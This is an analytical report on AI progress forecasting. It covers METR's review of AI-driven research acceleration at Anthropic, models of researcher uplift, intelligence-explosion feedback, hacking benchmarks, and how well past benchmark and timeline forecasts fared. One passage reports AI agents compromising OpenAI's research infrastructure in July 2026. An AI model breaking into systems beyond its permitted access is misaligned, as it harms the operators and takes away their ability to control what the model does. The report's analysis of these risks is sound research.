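METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). METR did not calculate the 80% from the index, and outsiders cannot check most of the reasons for it. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic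 removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help its competitors. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

An earlier risk report, which Anthropic wrote in August, shows how much a company's omissions can matter. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97.

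The factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a warning threshold. The threshold is crossed when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. An index with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8 cannot settle whether they had, because the interval includes values on both sides of 2.

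### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Suppose training compute and better algorithms normally contribute one unit of progress each, for a total of two. If compute still contributes one unit, doubling the total to four requires three units from algorithms. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, tripling algorithmic progress without more experiments takes nine times (3²) as much labor.

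Cotra estimates the required uplift at four to nine times, allowing for uncertainty about the speedup and AI's share of it. She raises this to perhaps ten times because researchers use up the easiest improvements sooner when they work faster. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12 times. METR's second productivity trial found much lower uplifts, but its participants were open-source programmers using older models.

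Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes how much of the credit belongs to AI. He uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labor^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Doubling the pace of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labor if research compute grows no faster than before, but only twice as much if research compute also doubles. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to give faster researchers more compute for experiments, and that counting this extra compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. METR's conclusion about training compute does not rule out his argument, which is about compute for testing ideas.

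### What follows about an intelligence explosion

METR's finding led Lifland and colleagues to move their forecasts for automated AI research into 2027. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a weaker conclusion and separates the question of how soon AI will fully automate AI research from the question of whether an intelligence explosion would follow, with progress accelerating until it produced superintelligence.

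Davidson considers the finding strong evidence for earlier automation, since AI is already better at research than he had realized and is improving faster. For an explosion, it has to feed back on itself strongly enough to go on accelerating without faster growth in compute. He divides the feedback into three stages:

| Stage | What Davidson infers |
|---|---|
| A higher index value provides more research labor | Much stronger than he had thought |
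| More labor increases total research effort | Somewhat stronger, though a shortage of compute could still limit it |
| More effort raises the index | Slightly stronger |

The middle stage is the most doubtful. Some economists expected extra labor to achieve little without extra compute, and Davidson thinks a doubled pace rules out the strongest version of that view. A bottleneck could still appear later, when AI has made labor abundant and researchers are waiting for experiments to finish. Some better algorithms may also work only in larger models, which would make progress depend on bigger training runs. METR found no foreseeable bottleneck, which is some evidence against these possibilities.

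Davidson's inference about the middle stage assumes that labor growth accelerated while compute growth did not. If Tadepalli is right that research compute rose along with labor, the doubled pace is much weaker evidence about whether labor alone would be enough.

An invented example shows why one measured speedup cannot answer the second question. These are index points gained per year under three strengths of feedback:

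| Feedback | Before AI helped | Now | A year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakens as ideas get harder to find | 10 | 20 | 17 | 15 |
| Just offsets the difficulty | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Outgrows the difficulty | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |

METR's ratio corresponds to the first two columns, which are the same in every row, so it can't distinguish the last row, the only explosion, from the others. Davidson thinks an explosion may or may not happen. He expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if the pace then stays constant, and he thinks that alone would be more than society can handle.

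Most of the public evidence for the speedup comes from tests with clear answers, so it is unclear whether Anthropic's models are also improving twice as fast at choosing research directions. If they aren't, planning and judgment will take up a growing share of researchers' time and weaken the feedback loop.

### Hacking tests and real software

Hacking benchmarks contain tasks such as breaking into a practice system or reproducing a known flaw. According to *AI Scales Cyberattacks Rapidly, Boosts Startups 1.9x*, Lyptus Research combined several of them, including Cybench, with 291 new tasks that security professionals helped calibrate. Lyptus found that the ability of the best models had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released from 2024 onward. By early 2026, the best models succeeded half the time at tasks that take an expert just over three hours.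 Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's general software tasks, so that figure would have overstated its hacking ability.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations because of its hacking ability and asked them to use it to secure their software. This provided a test of that ability outside the benchmarks. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence that June, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a clear jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. At the recent doubling time that Lyptus measured, seven months of progress would multiply the length of task a model can complete by about 2.3.

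This difference may partly reflect what people can measure. An attempt to exploit a flaw either works or fails, so researchers can give two models the same flaws and compare success rates. They can't calculate a success rate for finding flaws in real software, because nobody knows how many there are. If a new model reports 500 flaws and an older one reported 100, the new model may be five times better, or its users may have searched five times as much code. Some reports will be duplicates or false alarms, and others will describe flaws too minor to matter. A fair comparison would give both models the same code and budget, and have experts check every report without knowing which model wrote it.

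Average success rates can also understate the danger from hacking. An attacker with many targets may need to succeed only once, and so can use AI that is too unreliable for an employer. A method that works on 1% of independent attempts has a 63% chance of working at least once in a hundred attempts. If success on hacking tasks fell with task length as it did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on METR's tasks, a model would succeed 10% of the time on tasks about 13 times as long as those it completes half the time. But repetition doesn't help with a task the model always fails. Real targets are also harder than benchmarks, which seldom include defenders who might notice failed attempts and block further ones.

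On July 20, 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with tighter restrictions. In August, it moved its Astra model to higher-security environments because of preliminary evidence that the model might have "critical" hacking ability, a category in OpenAI's safety rules. Unlike a test score, the July incident shows that AI agents can hack real systems. But a success rate can't be calculated from one incident, and a rise in such incidents could come from more capable agents, more agents running, or better detection by companies.

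## Which measures have forecast better

People care more about incidents like OpenAI's than about scores on hacking tests, but forecasters have much more practice predicting scores. Anyone choosing a measure needs to know how accurately people have predicted it and whether it turned out to be good evidence about anything that matters. By 2024, for instance, it was easy to predict that AI would soon master MMLU, but this was very weak evidence about the future of legal work.

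### MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt, who had helped create both MMLU and a set of competition problems called MATH, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that pays forecasters for accuracy. They predicted the best score on four benchmarks as of June 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
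| Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Recognizing images altered to fool AI | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were both outside the forecasters' 90% ranges. The forecasters still did better than Steinhardt, who had expected even slower progress.

The MATH forecast was far too low because of one model, Minerva, which Google had trained on mathematical text and announced in the last days of June 2022. Until then, the best published score was 6.9%, the same as when the forecasters started. If Google had announced Minerva a week later, the forecast would have been too high. A record on a single benchmark can jump like this whenever one company decides to work on it.

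The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, continued into the autumn, so participants had time to take Minerva into account. They forecast scores for June 2025, and when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Institute checked their accuracy in 2025, and reported the average probability that each group had given to what actually happened:

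| Outcome | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the gold medal was 2035, ten years too late, and the experts' was 2030. The same superforecasters expected AI to pass a demanding set of tests around 2060, so that date deserves less trust now. Test scores cannot show whether their doubts about explosive economic growth are right.

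The two groups were about equally accurate across all the questions that had resolved, including those on other subjects. The Institute also found no clear link between people's accuracy and how much long-run risk they expected.

### The AI Digest surveys

Forecasters did much better in a survey by AI Digest, a publisher of explanations of AI. It asked 421 people, mostly recruited through social media and its newsletter, to predict AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, so they were more bullish than most experts. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

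| Measure | Starting value | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the top national problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

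The FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. People who answered before the announcement were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterward were about 10% too high, which left the overall median almost exactly equal to the result.

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was also worse than it looks, because errors near the top of a scale always look small in percentage points. o3 had already reached 71.7%, or odds of about 2.5 to 1. Forecasters expected the odds to nearly triple by the end of the year, but the odds rose by a factor of only 1.7.

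The forecasts were most clearly wrong on Cybench. Some respondents just reasoned that the tasks were hard instead of extending the existing trend. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because of the scrutiny that would follow.

The revenue forecast started from $4.7 billion, which was too low because the OpenAI part dated from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to grow two- or threefold, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct figure, but it grew 4.8-fold.

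About a third of respondents also gave ranges that they were 80% confident would contain the result. On the five benchmarks, an average of 81% of these ranges did, so these respondents had a realistic sense of how wrong they might be about test scores. They were overconfident about revenue, where only 58% of the ranges contained the result.

The forecasters did no better on questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. Their median probabilities of an increase were 60% for hacking, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. All three ratings rose. That gives a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than always saying 50%, though three ratings by one company are a tiny sample.

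Lifland writes in the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" put the world on track for the respondents' median date of 2030. But respondents with later dates predicted the benchmarks about as well, so the same reasoning would also support a later date.

AI Digest ran the survey again in January 2026 and added questions about uplift. It can't score the full set until the year ends.

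### Grading *AI 2027*

Most forecasters predict a few numbers at a time, but *AI 2027* gave a whole trajectory, so its pace can be compared with that of actual events. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated a pace for each prediction. In February they put overall progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, meaning that something expected to take ten months takes a little over fifteen. By August the AI Futures Project had raised the estimate to 70–90%. Todd considers the scenario's record one of the best of any forecast.

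| Measure | *AI 2027* | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| OpenAI's annualized revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Top AI company's annualized revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |

The estimate of overall pace depends on the averaging method. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo got 58–66% by averaging over categories of prediction, 75% by averaging over individual predictions, and 84% by taking the median of individual predictions. They considered the lower figures better. The rise to 70–90% is also hard to interpret because the August grading left out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, where AI had gained only 2.5 of the 13 points the scenario expected.

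The grade for time horizons has a different problem, which is that it depends on the curve used for comparison. Progress was at 104% of the pace of a central run of the April 2025 forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace of the curve that the AI Futures Project published, which contained an error. A reader who relied on the published graph would have expected much faster progress than the forecasters did.

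Uplift got by far the worst grade, mostly because the forecasters' starting estimate was too high. When they wrote the scenario, METR had not yet published its first trial, in which experienced programmers were slower with AI. Uplift did grow during 2025, but the AI Futures Project later explained that its estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally believed for early 2025.

Then in November Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's work at Anthropic that AI's speedup of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Coding uplift and the overall speedup of research are different quantities, so the scenario could be too fast on one and too slow on the other. Still, the shift from far behind the scenario to ahead of it within nine months is probably due as much to new estimates as to advances in AI.

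If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, full coding automation would arrive in late 2027 and superintelligence in mid-2029. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, which pushed those dates back to mid-2028 and mid-2030. This part of the scenario remains untested. Because it expects trends to steepen in 2027, it could be wrong even if the forecasts for 2025 and 2026 were right because trends continued.

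### METR's 2025 line and Cotra's 2026 forecast

METR's March 2025 trend is the easiest to check, because it had a stated doubling time and a clear starting point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and 20 months later Kinniment and colleagues reported up to 27 hours. That is five doublings, or one every four months.

Kwa and colleagues emphasized the seven-month doubling time, but they also saw a hint of faster growth. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the faster doubling time was three to five months, based on only six data points.

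| Doubling time | Implied horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 7 months, the trend since 2019 | 6 hours |
| 5 months | 13 hours |
| 4 months | 27 hours |
| 3 months | 85 hours |

The long-run trend was too low by a factor of 4.5 and would not have reached 27 hours until early 2028. The middle of the speculative range was exactly right, but there was no good way to know in March 2025 that it would be, and the top of the range was six times the bottom.

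The faster trend did not look certain a few months later, either. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, wrote that there had been reasonably compelling arguments for expecting a horizon of eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. Greenblatt estimated that horizons had been doubling every 135 days in 2025, a rate that would lead to a horizon of 19 hours by November 2026.

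The 27-hour figure comes from new tasks, and METR's previous change of tasks raised the horizon of the same model, GPT-5, by 55%. If the latest change had the same effect, the horizon on the old scale would be about 17 hours. That is still almost three times what the seven-month trend implied, so the conclusion that progress sped up still holds after a correction of this size.

Cotra, who had come third in the 2025 AI Digest survey, faced the same choice of trends in January 2026. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours to allow for the faster trend, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

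Within two months she called this forecast much too conservative, because Claude Opus 4.6 was already about halfway there and had solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least once. In her March post for Planned Obsolescence, she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. She also argued that very long projects are often collections of shorter ones, so AI that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might be able to continue working on projects of almost any size.

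The January forecast now looks better than the March revision. At the recent rate, a 27-hour horizon in late November would grow to about 35 hours by New Year, which is inside her original range. Reaching 100 hours would take almost seven months. The comparison is not quite fair to the revision, because she was guessing about tasks like METR's old ones, and the new ones are harder. But METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was very uncertain, so it was a weak reason to quadruple the forecast.

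After o3's sudden gain on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's reviewer of the AI Digest survey expected the score to pass 50% by the end of 2025, and thought even 75% was reasonable. It reached 40.7%. Forecasters have underestimated progress more often than they have overestimated it, but a dramatic new result can lead them to expect too much.

### Extending trends or asking experts

Researchers compared trend-based forecasts with expert opinion long before anyone tried either on language models. In 2013, Shannon Fye and colleagues reviewed several hundred old technology forecasts whose dates had passed, and found that those based on quantitative trends had done better than those based on expert opinion. Jing Meng and colleagues made a more controlled comparison in 2021. They compared expert forecasts of what energy technologies such as solar panels would cost in 2019 with forecasts from simple statistical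 models of past costs. The models did better for the six technologies with enough data, though nearly all the methods underestimated progress.

AI forecasts show a similar pattern. By his own scoring, Brundage's Atari extrapolations did better than his other forecasts in 2017, and respondents who ignored the trend on Cybench expected too little progress. Todd also blames some of his misses on reading trends in percentage points. A rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because the odds roughly double each time. A forecaster who expects the second step to add only two points will greatly underestimate progress.

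But forecasters can extend a trend only if there is one. MATH had one low score when Hypermind's forecasters began, and uplift had no reliable measurements. When several trends were available, as with time horizons, forecasters had to use judgment to choose among them, and that choice affected the forecast more than the arithmetic did. Most of the forecasts that missed by decades also relied on judgment, because nobody had charted progress on famous unsolved problems. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

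The older studies are also less encouraging than they seem. Buyers care directly about the price of solar panels, so a good price forecast is useful on its own. With a good forecast of a benchmark score, forecasters still have to determine what the score means for work or research.

### The measures compared

| Measure | How well people have forecast it | How well it has predicted something that matters |
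|---|---|---|
| Single benchmarks | Badly for MATH and MMLU in 2022; well on most tests for 2025; too low on FrontierMath for 2026 | Well in mathematics; poorly for freelance work |
| Capability indexes | Slightly too low in one test over one year | Closely linked to time horizons; little evidence about whole jobs |
| Time horizon | Long-run trend too low by a factor of 4.5 after 20 months | At OpenAI, success on real tasks grew at a similar rate by the 50% standard and far more slowly by the 80% standard |
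| Training compute | Cotra was close on spending and chip prices and far too low on algorithms | Good for average test scores; no independent date for wider effects |
| Revenue | About half the true figure for 2025; too low again for 2026 | Shows what customers will pay; weak evidence about automation |
| Measured uplift | Experts got the direction wrong in METR's first trial | Closest to the pace of AI research, but estimates disagree widely |
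| Expert milestones | About right on average for the 2016 tasks; decades too late on major mathematics problems | Some matter in themselves; dates for full automation depend on wording |

Capability indexes have a short record. Their clearest weakness is that an index can correctly identify the best model without showing whether that model is good enough for real work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models at the top of its index.

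Training compute has worked best for predicting overall test scores, as in Owen's back-test, but any doubt about what the scores mean also applies to these forecasts.

Revenue has been harder to predict than most test scores, and even forecasters who expected fast technical progress underestimated it. The error looks smaller when measured in time, though. At the rate revenue grew in 2025, the AI Digest forecast of $16 billion was only about five months behind, while the superforecasters' date for Olympiad gold was ten years behind. For 2026, Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' combined revenue may have been too high.

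Uplift would be the most useful measure for anyone worried about AI speeding up its own development, but it needs better data. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a promising method that doesn't require people to work without AI. Participants spent up to eight hours speeding up a program that trains a model, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 did in eight, a 1.8x speedup.

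If METR repeated the experiment with each new generation of models, it could multiply the speedups together to get a trend. For example, two successive 1.8-fold speedups would make people about 3.2 times as fast as they were with the first model. But the pilot covered one task with a clear numerical goal, and speedups on such a task may not carry over to choosing what to research.

### Limits of the record

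The rows in the table are not independent tests, because progress sped up around 2024 and that one change made most forecasts of benchmarks, time horizons and revenue too low. Someone who had guessed "faster than the trend" for every row would have looked skilled on all of them, but the same guess would probably fail on every row if progress slowed in 2027.

Most of the checks also cover only a year or two. The six-year record of the 2016 survey is an exception, but it mixes easy tasks with hard ones. Some tests changed while people were forecasting scores on them. OSWorld's maintainers altered most of its tasks in July 2025, and the final RE-Bench score covered only five of the seven problems.

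Many forecasters grade themselves. Lifland helped write and grade *AI 2027*. He also decided how the AI Digest questions resolved while taking part himself, though he kept his entry anonymous for that reason. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its year-ahead predictions and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. It deserves credit for publishing the misses, but its 48% hit rate is impossible to judge without knowing how likely each prediction was. That rate would be excellent if each prediction had a one-in-five chance of coming true, and poor if each was nearly certain.

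Nobody can yet score a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, because the median dates from Cotra, Davidson, Epoch AI and the expert surveys are all still in the future. If early dates pass without transformative AI, that is only weak evidence about the forecasts' accuracy, because most forecasters gave it a low probability of arriving by then. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 can be checked sooner, but even if it is right, people will still have to find out how much automated research changes the rest of the economy.
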